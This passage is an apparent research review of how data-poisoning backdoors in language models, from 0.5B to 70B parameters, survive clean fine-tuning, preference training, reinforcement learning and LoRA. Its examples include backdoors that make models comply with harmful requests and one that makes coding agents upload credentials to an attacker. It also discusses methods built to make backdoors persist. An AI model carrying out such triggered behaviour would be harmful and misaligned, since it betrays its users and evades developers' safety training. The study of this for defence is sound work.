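The 500-document models would be a good starting point for a proper test, because all four sizes ended pretraining with backdoors of roughly equal strength. Identical SFT on each of them, with the same perplexity measurement before and after, would show whether the 13B model loses more or less of its backdoor than the 600M one. The 250-document models would be a worse choice, since the smallest began with a much weaker backdoor than the others. Souly and colleagues continued clean training on other backdoored models, and the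 backdoors weakened, but the poisoning and the clean training both differed between models, so those tests do not isolate the effect of size.

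## October 2025: how backdoors in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters faded under clean training

Souly and colleagues also tested how quickly backdoors fade, using existing models instead of the 72 they had pretrained. These tests get much less attention than the finding that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor. Anthropic's summary of the study gives no figures for clean training, only the point that attackers still have to design attacks that resist post-training.

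The backdoor weakened in every test, but at very different speeds:

| Model | Planted behaviour | Clean training afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | Switching from English to German | 995 steps of ordinary pretraining | ASR fell slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps |
| Pythia 6.9B, with the poison mixed in several ways | Switching from English to German | At least 1,700 steps of ordinary pretraining | ASR started near 100% and fell at different speeds |
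| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Complying with harmful requests | 100,000 harmless samples | ASR near zero |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Switching from English to German | 100 German questions answered in English | ASR below 30% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Switching from English to German | 2,000 German questions answered in English | ASR almost zero |

### Continued pretraining on ordinary text

For the first test, Souly and colleagues took the Pythia checkpoint from step 142,000 of 143,000 and trained it on five fully poisoned batches. They then finished the original schedule with 995 steps of clean text.

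A logarithmic decline means that each tenfold increase in clean training removes about the same number of percentage points. If a backdoor lost 10 points between steps 10 and 100, it would lose another 10 by step 1,000 and another 10 by step 10,000. Under this pattern, an early drop in ASR would not continue at the same pace. The pattern must end eventually because ASR cannot go below zero, but 995 steps are too few to show when.

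Continued pretraining on clean text also made the backdoor more precise. Pythia quickly stopped responding to most phrases that merely resembled the trigger, while the real trigger lost its effect only slowly. Souly and colleagues point out that this helps an attacker whose poison appears early in training, because the backdoor becomes harder to detect.

### Why one number cannot describe persistence

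The longer test started from several poisoned versions of Pythia, which differed in how many poisoned samples went into each poisoned batch and how often such a batch appeared. Souly and colleagues then continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. At 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, that is about 3.6 billion tokens, or a little over 1% of Pythia's full pretraining.

All the backdoors started near 100% ASR, but they faded at different speeds and the curves crossed. A backdoor that was ahead early in the clean training could therefore be behind later. An invented example with a baseline b of zero shows the problem:

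| Invented figures | ASR before | After 100 clean steps | After 1,700 clean steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor A | 99% | 90% (retained share 0.91) | 30% (retained share 0.30) |
| Backdoor B | 99% | 70% (retained share 0.71) | 50% (retained share 0.51) |

A is more persistent after 100 steps and B is more persistent after 1,700, so which one is more persistent depends on the amount of clean training.

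A half-life or a decay rate wouldn't capture this crossing. Suppose every backdoor faded as ASR = A · e^(−kt), where A is the starting level, t is the number of clean steps and k is the rate of decay. Two curves with the same A could never cross, because the one with the larger k would be lower at every later step. Describing curves that cross takes at least two numbers besides A, such as one for the early loss and one for how quickly the loss slows down. Researchers would do better to publish the whole curve.

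The crossing also complicates comparisons between model sizes. If A were in a small model and B in a large one, the small model would seem to keep its backdoor better after 100 steps but worse after 1,700.

Starting both models at the same ASR is not enough either. ASR cannot exceed 100%, so two backdoors near that limit may differ in how firmly the model has learned them. In the Pythia runs, backdoors with the same model and planted behaviour looked equally strong at the start but faded differently.

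### Clean fine-tuning of Llama

In the Llama test, Souly and colleagues moved all the poisoned samples to the beginning of supervised fine-tuning, along with the harmful requests that the model was supposed to refuse, and used only harmless samples after that. After 100,000 harmless samples, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

Pythia was trained on far more text in its test than Llama, yet kept more of its backdoor. Even at 1,000 tokens per sample, the Llama run's 100,000 samples would total 100 million tokens, under 3% of what Pythia was trained on in 1,700 steps. But Souly and colleagues count about 32,000 weight updates for the Llama run, nearly twenty times as many as in the Pythia test. The number of updates may matter more than the amount of text, but this is only a possible explanation, because the models, planted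 behaviours and learning rates also differ.

Twenty poisoned samples were enough to plant a backdoor in Llama when they came at the beginning of fine-tuning, but not when they came at the end. This is surprising because no clean training follows the later samples to weaken their effect. With 100 or more poisoned samples, poisoning at the end worked very well.

Souly and colleagues infer that harmless fine-tuning prevents 20 poisoned samples from planting a backdoor but does not completely erase one they have already planted. They also describe poison placed at the beginning of training as mostly ineffective by the end, so the 20 early samples probably left only a weak backdoor. To save computation, they tested fewer poison counts for these orderings, so the range between 20 and 100 is poorly covered.

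Souly and colleagues found that late poison failed both when they lowered the learning rate steadily during fine-tuning and when they kept it constant. A falling rate would make the last updates too small to teach the model much, but that does not explain the failure at a constant rate.

Clean samples therefore made Llama less susceptible to the poison when they came before it and weakened the backdoor when they came after it. The ASR at the end of fine-tuning combines both effects, so an experiment that varies only the poison's position cannot measure persistence separately.

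### Fine-tuning that opposes the planted behaviour

Souly and colleagues also simulated alignment training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model to behave safely. They used answering in German as a stand-in for harmful behaviour. They then wrote 2,000 examples in which a user asks a question in German and the model answers in English.

Souly and colleagues applied this to two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that they had fine-tuned on 10,000 samples, of which 90 or 180 were poisoned. Between 50 and 100 of the new examples reduced ASR sharply, and 100 or more brought it below 30%, though not to zero. Removing most of the backdoor therefore took about as many examples as planting it. They caution that OpenAI's service probably uses LoRA or a similar method, which would confine the backdoor to relatively few weights.

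For Pythia, they trained on all 2,000 examples that opposed the planted behaviour, in 250 steps. ASR fell almost to zero whether or not they had first fine-tuned the model on 52,000 general instructions.

These examples count as clean data because they contain no poison. But a German question with an English answer trains directly against the planted behaviour, whereas ordinary fine-tuning data is unrelated to the backdoor.

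Developers can write corrective data without knowing or including the trigger, but they have to know or guess the behaviour that the trigger causes. The simulated alignment examples taught the model to avoid German even where German would be natural, and this carried over to prompts containing the trigger. Ordinary safety training does not target a sudden change of language, so the simulated result is weak evidence of how well the German backdoor would survive real post-training. A drawback is that the examples also train the model to answer German speakers in English.

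### How much the choice of clean data matters

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of unrelated and corrective data. It used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with up to eight backdoors. To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained a model for 20 steps on web text in which 1% of the samples contained the backdoor's trigger followed by the normal continuation. At 1,024 samples per step, this came to about 200 corrective samples among some 20,000 ordinary ones. A control run used the same kind of text without the corrective samples.

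In Llama 3.1 8B, the control run left the backdoors intact, while the corrective samples removed the backdoor they targeted and sometimes others. Training the model to ignore the trigger for German also suppressed the backdoor that switched its output to French, although the training data never contained the French trigger. But removing a backdoor that made the model write one fixed sentence left the French backdoor almost unchanged.

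Bouger and colleagues found that such spillover was most likely when the two removals changed the model's internal activity in similar ways. They caution that all their triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the model may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. The control run was also brief. Souly and colleagues' longer Pythia test used more than forty times as much clean text, and its backdoors did fade.

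Enough training on unrelated data can remove a backdoor completely, but the result depends on which data a developer uses. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* tests three collections of text on the same backdoored model, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters. The attack success rate was 97% before the clean training, compared with 6% for the original unpoisoned model.

| Clean text | ASR afterwards | Retained share |
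|---|---|---|
| Books | 6% | 0 |
| Web pages | 13% | 0.08 |
| Wikipedia articles | 37% | 0.34 |

Training on the Wikipedia text left a third of the backdoor in place. It also reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs to 73%, compared with 83% for the original model. All the retained shares here use the original model's 6% as the baseline.

In the same experiments, the number of clean steps needed to remove a backdoor did not seem to depend on how many steps the attacker had used to plant it. Similarly, Llama's attack success rate ended near zero regardless of the number of poisoned samples.

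In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to plant a backdoor in Gemini Nano, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters. The backdoor made the model insert a fixed secret key into its code when it received a particular request. Further fine-tuning on ordinary programming tasks removed the backdoor without targeting it. The model then produced no part of the key, and the perplexity of the planted answer was above 750 in every case, compared with close to 1 in the models that had reproduced a whole key.

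Hubinger and colleagues had found that safety training barely weakened their backdoors, and Lin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The first is that their own measure was stricter, because it required the exact key. But the high perplexity suggests that the model had lost the key and was not just making small errors in it. The second is that their backdoor was unlike the clean data, whereas the backdoors of Hubinger and colleagues resembled the safety data. It is not obvious that this should make removal easier, and the description is debatable, because the trigger was itself a programming request and the clean data consisted of programming requests with normal answers. The clean training may therefore have been partly corrective.

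The kind of clean data also matters when it is mixed with the poisoned data instead of used for training afterward. The strengthening effect that Clarke and colleagues found came from clean examples of the same task, and unrelated instruction data alone did not produce it.

### Only one model size in each test

Souly and colleagues tested each combination of planted behaviour and clean training on only one size of model. Comparing Pythia 6.9B with Llama 8B would not show how size affects persistence, because the two models are almost equally large and nearly everything else about the tests differs. GPT-3.5-turbo cannot be used for this comparison either, because its size is not public.

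In their discussion, Souly and colleagues say they have not assessed how likely backdoors are to survive realistic post-training, and they call the earlier findings by Zhang and colleagues and by Hubinger and colleagues inconclusive.

They are less careful in an appendix, where they write that their pretraining attacks do not persist through post-training and that this agrees with Zhang and colleagues' failed attempt to plant compliance with harmful requests. The statement in the discussion is better supported, because training on two thousand examples aimed at one known behaviour is a small part of what a developer does in post-training, and Zhang and colleagues later concluded that their models had never reliably learned to comply with harmful requests. A year later, Hu and colleagues applied clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning to models of three sizes that had been backdoored in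 pretraining.

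## 2026: backdoors put through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning at several sizes

The clean-training tests of 2025 each used one size of model. In 2026, several groups put backdoored models of different sizes through the same clean training and measured ASR before and after, so the retained share can be calculated for each size. The results showed no consistent trend with size. In one study the backdoor disappeared at every size, in another the middle-sized model kept the most, and in a third the smallest did.

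### Clean preference training left every model at zero

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Llama-3 8B, in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. During SFT, they planted a backdoor that made the models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The training data contained 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. Their poison rates are percentages of the refusal examples only, so 2% means 90 poisoned samples, or less than 0.4% of the whole dataset. That was enough to raise ASR above 90%, while the models still refused nearly all harmful requests without the trigger.

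The researchers then ran either DPO or PPO on clean data from the part of HH-RLHF in which people judged which of two answers was less harmful. ASR fell to near zero in all four models. The DPO runs started from a weaker backdoor, planted with about 22 poisoned samples, but using more poisoned samples did not help it survive. In the 1.7B model, ASR after clean DPO was 0% even when 180 of the refusals were poisoned.

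This data is corrective, like the German questions with English answers that Souly and colleagues used. Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors mostly survived safety training, so the result does not hold for every backdoor.

The result also doesn't show which size keeps the backdoor longer, because every model ended at the floor. Suppose the 1.7B model lost its backdoor a tenth of the way through DPO and the 8B model lost it nine tenths of the way through. The larger model would be far more persistent, yet both would score zero at the end. The zeros are also somewhat uncertain, since each ASR comes from 250 harmful requests. If none of the 250 succeeds, the true rate could still be about 1.5%. The result does rule out an 8B model keeping a substantial part of this backdoor through this training, since its retained share can hardly be above 0.02.

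Sanderson and colleagues also used a finer measure, the grade that a reward model trained on clean data gave each answer. A slightly more harmful answer would get a lower grade even if it did not count as compliance. After clean DPO, the grades with and without the trigger overlapped, and clean PPO brought the triggered grades back to the level of an unpoisoned model, so this measure was at the floor too.

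The researchers conclude that preference training deactivated the backdoor without erasing it. Their evidence is that poisoning 5% of the reward model's data did almost nothing alone, but produced a working backdoor in the larger models when the SFT data was also poisoned.

The conclusion is plausible for PPO because they ran it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place. But the evidence is indirect. In those runs, poisoned preference training replaced clean preference training, so the backdoor may never have been inactive. In a more direct test, they ran clean DPO first and then PPO with a poisoned reward model, and the backdoor from SFT did not come back in Llama-3 8B. Qwen3 8B gave a similar result. Huang and colleagues provide better evidence that something remains. They removed the backdoor from an 8B model and still found traces of the trigger in its middle layers.

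One result in the study did depend on size. When both the SFT data and the reward model's data were poisoned, the 1.7B model never showed the backdoor after PPO, even with 10% of the comparisons falsified, while the larger models did. This result concerns how poisoning at two stages combines, and the experiment involved no clean training.

### Coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters

Zhan and colleagues narrowly avoided a floor effect. They studied software-fixing agents built on Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Qwen3-Coder model with 30 billion. The backdoor made the agent upload a credentials file to an attacker's server when it found the trigger in the code or the task description.

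They planted it with 1,000 updates to the full model, using pairs of examples that were identical except for the trigger and the agent's response to it. They then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean recordings of agents that had solved software problems. This supervised fine-tuning took 3,000 updates of eight examples each, or nearly five passes through the data. Reinforcement learning on other software tasks followed.

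ASR here is the share of 100 partly completed tasks, each containing the trigger, in which the model's next action was the planted command. An unpoisoned model could not guess the attacker's address in that command, so b is effectively zero and the retained share is the final ASR.

| Model | ASR before clean training | After SFT (95% interval) | After reinforcement learning (95% interval) | Retained share at the end |
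|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% (4–15) | 7% (3–14) | 0.07 |
| 7B | 100% | 20% (13–29) | 20% (13–29) | 0.20 |
| 30B | 100% | 7% (3–14) | 8% (4–15) | 0.08 |

The intervals in the table are calculated here from the published counts. For k successes in n tests, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 8 successes in 100 tests, the centre is (0.08 + 0.019) / 1.038 = 0.096 and the half-width is 0.054, so the range is about 4% to 15%.

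These results don't show whether the 3B or the 30B model kept more of the backdoor after SFT. The 30B model may have kept anywhere from a third as much as the 3B model to a little over twice as much. The 7B model probably kept more than either, but a peak in the middle is not a trend with size. Its interval slightly overlaps that of the 3B model, but a direct comparison puts the gap between them at 2 to 22 percentage points.

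The intervals also cover only the error from the choice of test inputs. Repeating the whole training run could change the result much more. Hu and colleagues trained three copies of the same 1.7B model with the same kind and amount of poison, and ASR after SFT ranged from 29% to 87% with 32 attempts per prompt. Zhan and colleagues used a single random seed for SFT in their 3B and 7B runs.

The 30B model is an especially poor guide to the effect of size because it belongs to a newer family and is a mixture of experts, with only about 3 billion parameters active for any one token. By active parameters, it is closer to the 3B model than to the 7B one. It scored almost the same as the 3B model, but one pair of models is not enough to establish whether total or active parameter count matters.

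Planting the backdoor also badly damaged the 30B model. Before the backdoor, it solved 101 of 300 problems on SWE-bench Lite, a test of fixing real software, and afterwards it solved only 20. The smaller models solved none before and a few afterwards, so when clean training started, the 30B model was not much more capable at this work than the other two.

The models all started with an ASR of 100%, but some had learned the backdoor more firmly than others. Zhan and colleagues measured how much probability each model gave to the planted command, on a scale where a higher score means a stronger backdoor. The 3B model scored 9.5, the 30B model 10.0 and the 7B model 10.9. The 7B model, which kept the most of its backdoor, also had the strongest one at the start, so at least part of its lead may have nothing to do with persistence. Zhan and colleagues also connect survival to how much clean updates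 counteract the backdoor.

### Different tests put the same models in a different order

In their main test, Zhan and colleagues placed the trigger at a random point in the agent's work, and in another they placed it at the first opportunity. They also report results from an earlier split of their data, in which a few examples appeared in more than one of the planting, clean training and test sets.

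| ASR after SFT → after reinforcement learning | 3B | 7B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 8% → 7% | 20% → 20% | 7% → 8% |
| Trigger at the first opportunity | 0% → 0% | 2% → 2% | 6% → 12% |
| Main test, earlier division of the data | 49% → 55% | 40% → 44% | not reported |

Each row suggests a different answer. In the second row, ASR rises at each step in size, which on its own would suggest that larger models keep backdoors better. In the third row, the 3B model is ahead of the 7B one, but the lead is within the margin of error (39–59% against 31–50% after SFT).

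The most important comparison is between the first and third rows. The 3B model kept 8% of its backdoor with one division of the data and 49% with the other, a much bigger difference than any between sizes. Only two complete examples used for planting reappeared in the clean SFT data, probably too few to explain the gap alone. The earlier division may also have had more overlap in individual software tasks, and chance differences between training runs may have contributed. Whatever the cause, ASR differed by about 40 points after an unplanned change in the data, so an effect of size would have to be very large to stand out.

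When Zhan and colleagues continued the clean SFT of the 7B model, another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 recordings lowered ASR only from 20% to 17%. Starting from that point, 3,100 updates on new recordings lowered it to 2%. Shen and colleagues had seen the same pattern in BERT. The comparison is imperfect because the new recordings were of failed attempts at the tasks and a control run on the old data was much shorter. Still, it suggests that the 20% reflects what this dataset could remove, and that the three sizes might rank differently with a larger dataset. Zhan and colleagues did not repeat the extension at 3B or 30B.

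### Reinforcement learning changed little after SFT

In the main test, reinforcement learning changed ASR by no more than one percentage point at any model size. Zhan and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that has a model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score better than the others. The reward depended on whether the agent fixed the software, so it discouraged the planted command only when that command got in the way of the fix.

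The reinforcement learning also used a learning rate at most a hundredth of the one used in SFT, and it ran for 150 updates instead of 3,000. The optimiser moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per update, so the weights could move only about 1/2,000 as far as during SFT. The backdoor's survival is therefore weak evidence about whether it would survive longer or more aggressive reinforcement learning.

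The reinforcement learning stage also differed across sizes. The 3B model trained on 8 tasks per update, or 1,200 in total, while the other two trained on 32 per update, or 4,800 in total. ASR hardly changed in any of them, so this probably didn't affect the main result, but it would matter in using these runs to compare how the sizes respond to reinforcement learning.

ASR sometimes rose. With the earlier data split and the trigger at the first opportunity, it went from 51% to 70% in the 7B model during reinforcement learning. The choice of 100 test inputs cannot explain so large a change. Zhan and colleagues do not identify the cause, and note that they have not shown the increases to be reproducible.

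Hu and colleagues also used GRPO after SFT and DPO, and report ASR after each stage. Their most effective trigger was an ordinary-looking kind of file path. The table shows how much of that backdoor remained from the end of SFT to the end of GRPO. Each ASR is the mean of three training runs.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR with 32 attempts, after SFT → after GRPO | 14.2% → 13.1% | 55.9% → 51.9% | 92.0% → 92.7% |
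| Share kept | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| ASR with a single attempt, after SFT → after GRPO | 0.7% → 0.7% | 14.1% → 10.9% | 48.7% → 50.9% |
| Share kept | too low to compare | 0.77 | 1.05 |

Almost all of the difference between sizes was already there when SFT ended. After that, the three models kept similar shares of their remaining backdoor behaviour by the 32-attempt measure. By the single-attempt measure, the backdoor eroded more at 1.7B than at 4B. This is only weak evidence that the larger model keeps it better, because the three 1.7B runs ended between 1.5% and 25.7%.

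If larger models hold on to a planted association better, as Hu and colleagues suggest, the effect must occur mostly during SFT. Their experiment cannot isolate it there because the backdoor also first becomes visible during SFT. Their reinforcement learning was short, too, with ten passes through 200 tasks.

*Kerkoporta* (2026) reports a similar pattern in backdoored coding agents, including one with 9 billion parameters. Planting the backdoor had made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. A short phase of reinforcement learning restored their performance and left ASR essentially unchanged. After 22 steps, the 9B agent outperformed the clean model on one benchmark.

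PPO had the opposite effect in the experiments of Sanderson and colleagues, most likely because their reward model favoured harmless answers. Any triggered request that led to a harmful answer would have earned a low reward, whereas a reward for working software doesn't penalise a backdoor that the training tasks never trigger. Souly and colleagues found the same difference between corrective and unrelated data, as did Bouger and colleagues.

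### Fading in models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters

The study with the clearest difference between sizes used the smallest models. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted backdoors in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and in Llama 3.2 1B. The models learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, but to give a stock refusal when the trigger was present.

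Clean training came in two rounds. The first used clean film reviews, the task the backdoor targeted. The second used programming and mathematics problems with some clean film reviews mixed in, as a developer might do to keep the model from forgetting the first task.

Cui and colleagues tested an ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger made of rare tokens, and another whose trigger they had tuned to be easy for the models to learn.

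| ASR | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, before clean training | 100% | 87% | 46% |
| After clean film reviews | 70% | 4% | 0% |
| After programming and mathematics | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Tuned trigger, before clean training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After clean film reviews | 91% | 77% | 4% |
| After programming and mathematics | 15% | 29% | 17% |

With the fixed trigger, the smallest model kept 70% of its backdoor after the first round, the 1B model about 5%, and the 1.5B model none. The 1.5B model had only half learned the backdoor to begin with, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem that larger models lose backdoors faster.

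The tuned trigger removes that problem because all three models started at 100%. After the first round they were in the same order, at 91%, 77% and 4%. Cui and colleagues describe this as a sharp deterioration with scale.

That reading is doubtful because the models also had different triggers, which were 3 tokens long in the 0.5B model, 15 in the 1B model and 10 in the 1.5B model. The study does not show how much of the difference in results comes from the trigger and how much from the model. The 1B model also belongs to a different family, so only the two Qwen2.5 models can be used to compare sizes within one family.

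Most of the pattern disappeared after the second round. ASR for the tuned trigger ended at 15%, 29% and 17%, and the two Qwen2.5 models were almost level. ASR in the 1.5B model rose from 4% to 17%, although the training data contained no poison. A developer who stopped testing after the first round would have thought the backdoor was nearly gone.

Cui and colleagues also inserted a backdoor by editing the weights directly. Its ASR stayed between 49% and 55% throughout in the two larger models but fell from 69% to about 50% in the 0.5B model. Taken at face value, this reverses the result for the fixed trigger, because the larger models kept more of the backdoor. But the study gives no ASR for an unpoisoned model. If the planted answer was one of the two possible verdicts on a review, an unpoisoned model would give it about half the time, and an ASR of 50% would mean that there was no backdoor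 left to measure.

### Tests above 30 billion parameters

Zhan and colleagues and Cui and colleagues also developed methods for making backdoors last longer, and these raised survival at every size they tested. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested another such method on eight models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, the largest of which is much bigger than any in the other two studies. They planted a backdoor that makes the models comply with harmful requests, then trained the models further on safety data, as a developer might to repair a suspect model.

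ASR in Llama 3.1 70B was 93.3% before this safety training and 95.7% after it. In GLM-4 32B it went from 87.0% to 86.5%, and in Qwen3.5 27B from 91.3% to 92.3%. If b is taken as zero, the retained shares are 1.03, 0.99 and 1.01, respectively.

These figures show that a 70-billion-parameter model can keep a backdoor through safety training. They don't show whether it keeps one better than a smaller model, because the attackers designed this backdoor to survive and it survived almost completely at each of these sizes.

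An ordinary backdoor would probably show differences between model sizes more clearly, because defences can weaken it substantially. In Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that a defence cut the ASR of an existing attack from 97.1% to 14.4%. Planting the same backdoor in the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and giving both identical safety training would test the effect of size over an about ninefold range.

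## Why the studies disagree: what changes along with model size

When researchers compare a 1B model with a 30B one, they often also change the fine-tuning method, the amount of pretraining per parameter, the strength of the planted backdoor and the model family. Each of these can affect how quickly clean training weakens the backdoor.

### How a clean training step weakens a backdoor

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. A backdoor's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the planted answer when the trigger is present. This loss is about 0.10 at a probability of 90% and about 4.6 at 1%, so a lower loss means a stronger backdoor. Clean training changes the backdoor's loss even though the developer never calculates it, because the backdoor and the clean task share the same weights.

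A gradient lists, for every weight, how steeply a loss rises as that weight increases. A clean training step moves the weights against the gradient of the clean loss, by an amount set by the learning rate η. Zhan and colleagues use the standard approximation for small steps to estimate what this does to the backdoor:

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η × (G_bd · G_cl)

G_bd is the gradient of the backdoor loss and G_cl is the gradient of the clean loss. Their dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is positive, a training step on the clean loss also lowers the backdoor loss, which strengthens the backdoor. If it is zero, the step leaves the backdoor roughly unchanged, and if it is negative, the step weakens the backdoor.

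Take an invented model with two weights, where G_bd = (3, 1), G_cl = (−2, 1), η = 0.01 and the backdoor loss is 0.10:

G_bd · G_cl = 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5

new backdoor loss ≈ 0.10 − 0.01 × (−5) = 0.15

The probability of the planted answer falls from about 90% to 86%. If the clean gradient were (−1, 3), the product would be zero and the probability would not change. If it were (2, 1), the product would be 7 and the probability would rise to 97%, even though the clean data does not contain the trigger.

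Over many steps, the effects add up:

final backdoor loss ≈ initial backdoor loss − η × (sum of G_bd · G_cl over all steps)

A backdoor's survival therefore depends on its initial strength and on how much the clean gradients oppose it. Zhan and colleagues measure strength as the negative logarithm of the initial backdoor loss. They measure gradient overlap, which they call compatibility, as the dot product of the clean and backdoor gradients divided by the length of the backdoor gradient, G_bd.

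To test whether backdoor strength and overlap matter, the researchers made variants of one backdoored model and gave them all the same supervised fine-tuning on clean data. Among variants with an overlap close to zero, the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning was 23% for the weakest backdoors and up to 95% for the strongest. Among variants of similar strength, ASR generally rose with overlap, though not at every step. Strength and overlap depend on the same weights, so the researchers could hold each one only approximately constant.

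The formula describes one small step, and both gradients change as training continues. It also assumes plain gradient descent, but common optimisers rescale each weight's update. A very strong backdoor probably has a tiny gradient at first, because the model has almost nothing left to learn about the planted answer. Applying the formula to the initial gradients would then give little erosion, but 3,000 clean updates cut ASR from 100% to between 7% and 20% in these experiments.

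### Strength and overlap at three sizes

Larger models might keep backdoors longer because gradients from different tasks overlap less. With more weights, a backdoor and a clean task could rely on different ones. Two random directions among N weights have a typical cosine of about 1/√N, which is 0.00003 for a billion weights and 0.000003 for a hundred billion. But gradients from the same model aren't random, since almost any text trains some of the same weights. The closest support is from Ramasesh and colleagues, who found that larger image models represented different tasks more separately. This explanation is still a hypothesis for backdoors in language models.

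Only Zhan and colleagues appear to have measured both strength and overlap at several model sizes. The table's third column shows their strength scores converted back to a loss, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Strength | Initial backdoor loss | Gradient overlap | ASR after clean SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 9.5 | 0.000075 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7B | 10.9 | 0.000018 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30B | 10.0 | 0.000045 | −0.135 | 7% |

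Neither quantity changes steadily with size. The 7B model had the strongest backdoor and the least opposition from the clean gradients, so the formula correctly predicts that it would keep the most. The 30B model's backdoor was stronger than the 3B model's but met more opposition, and the two ended up nearly equal. The largest model had the most negative overlap, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

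This is weak evidence because there are only three models, and the largest is a mixture of experts from a different family. Zhan and colleagues also measured overlap on different clean recordings from the ones they used for SFT. Their overlap score depends on the length of the clean gradient as well as its direction, so it can differ between models that separate the two tasks equally well.

### LoRA in place of full fine-tuning

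Full fine-tuning needs more computing resources as models grow, so researchers often use LoRA for larger ones. LoRA is much worse at removing backdoors. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) compares the two methods on classifiers built from BERT, RoBERTa (a similar model) and the decoder-only LLaMA. The backdoor made each model give the attacker's chosen label to text containing a rare word, and it worked on more than 95% of triggered inputs before clean training. The figures below, which the paper takes from a 2024 study by Shuai Zhao and others, show the attack success rate (ASR) after clean training.

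| Model | Clean film reviews: full / LoRA | Clean customer reviews: full / LoRA | Clean grammar judgements: full / LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78% / 100% | 43% / 93% | 100% / 100% |
| RoBERTa | 14% / 100% | 46% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| LLaMA | 34% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

LoRA left the backdoor nearly intact in every case. Full fine-tuning often weakened it but did not reliably remove it. Full fine-tuning had no effect when the clean task was judging grammar, probably because the attacker had planted that backdoor with film reviews, which have little to do with the new task. In LLaMA, after clean training on film reviews, the choice of fine-tuning method changed ASR by 66 percentage points. Zhan and colleagues found a gap of only 13 points between their best and worst model sizes.

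Researchers usually blame LoRA's low rank, which limits its update to changing the weights in only a few independent directions. Luong and Chen argue that the update is also too weak and points in the wrong directions. They analyse a simplified model in which one matrix of weights turns an input into a score for each label. After LoRA, the matrix is W + s × ΔW, where W is the original weights, ΔW the trained update and s a fixed scaling factor.

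On a triggered input, the original weights favour the attacker's label by at most ρ_bd × σ_pre. The update favours the correct label by at least s × ρ_eff × σ_Δ. Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the two matrices, which measure how much each can stretch an input. ρ_bd measures how strongly the original weights respond to the trigger, and ρ_eff measures how well the update supports the correct label despite the trigger. The correct label must win when the second quantity is larger than the first:

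s > (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

For example, if ρ_bd is 0.3, ρ_eff is 0.2, σ_pre is 20 and σ_Δ is 0.5, then s must exceed 60. Luong and Chen's ordinary LoRA runs used an s of 2 for BERT and RoBERTa and 1 for LLaMA. They found that σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_pre throughout BERT and RoBERTa. When they increased s after training LLaMA, ASR stayed near its maximum and then dropped sharply, but an s of 128 also reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs.

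The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the backdoor to stop working, so a backdoor could fail at a smaller s. The proof covers only a single layer of weights. Luong and Chen did not test whether the ratio σ_pre / σ_Δ changes with model size.

If a study fully fine-tunes its small models but uses LoRA on its large ones, backdoors would look more persistent in the large models. Using the same LoRA rank at every size would not entirely solve this problem, because LoRA would still train fewer parameters relative to the size of a larger model. At rank 16, the number of parameters it trains equals 3.1% of the weights in a square matrix of width 1,024 and 0.4% of those in one of width 8,192.

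The method used to plant a backdoor can also change with model size. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey that includes its own experiments, repeated an attack on AI agents that earlier researchers had carried out with LoRA-type methods on models of 6 to 13 billion parameters. LoRA could not plant the backdoor in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, so the survey used full fine-tuning instead. Comparing its results with the original ones would therefore mix the effects of size and method.

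### How much clean training the model receives

The learning rate times the number of steps roughly indicates how far clean training can move each weight. For Zhan and colleagues' clean SFT, this is 0.00005 × 3,000 = 0.15. For Bouger and colleagues' short control run, it is 0.00003 × 20 = 0.0006, which is 250 times smaller. That difference could explain why Zhan and colleagues' run removed most of a backdoor while Bouger and colleagues' run removed none, although the models, data and planted behaviours also differed.

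Researchers often change the amount of training along with the model. In the settings that Luong and Chen describe, BERT and RoBERTa made 20 passes through the clean data and LLaMA made only 5. The researchers also chose each learning rate from three values, the largest a hundred times the smallest. LLaMA kept its backdoor fully after clean training on customer reviews, but it had only a quarter as many passes in which to lose it.

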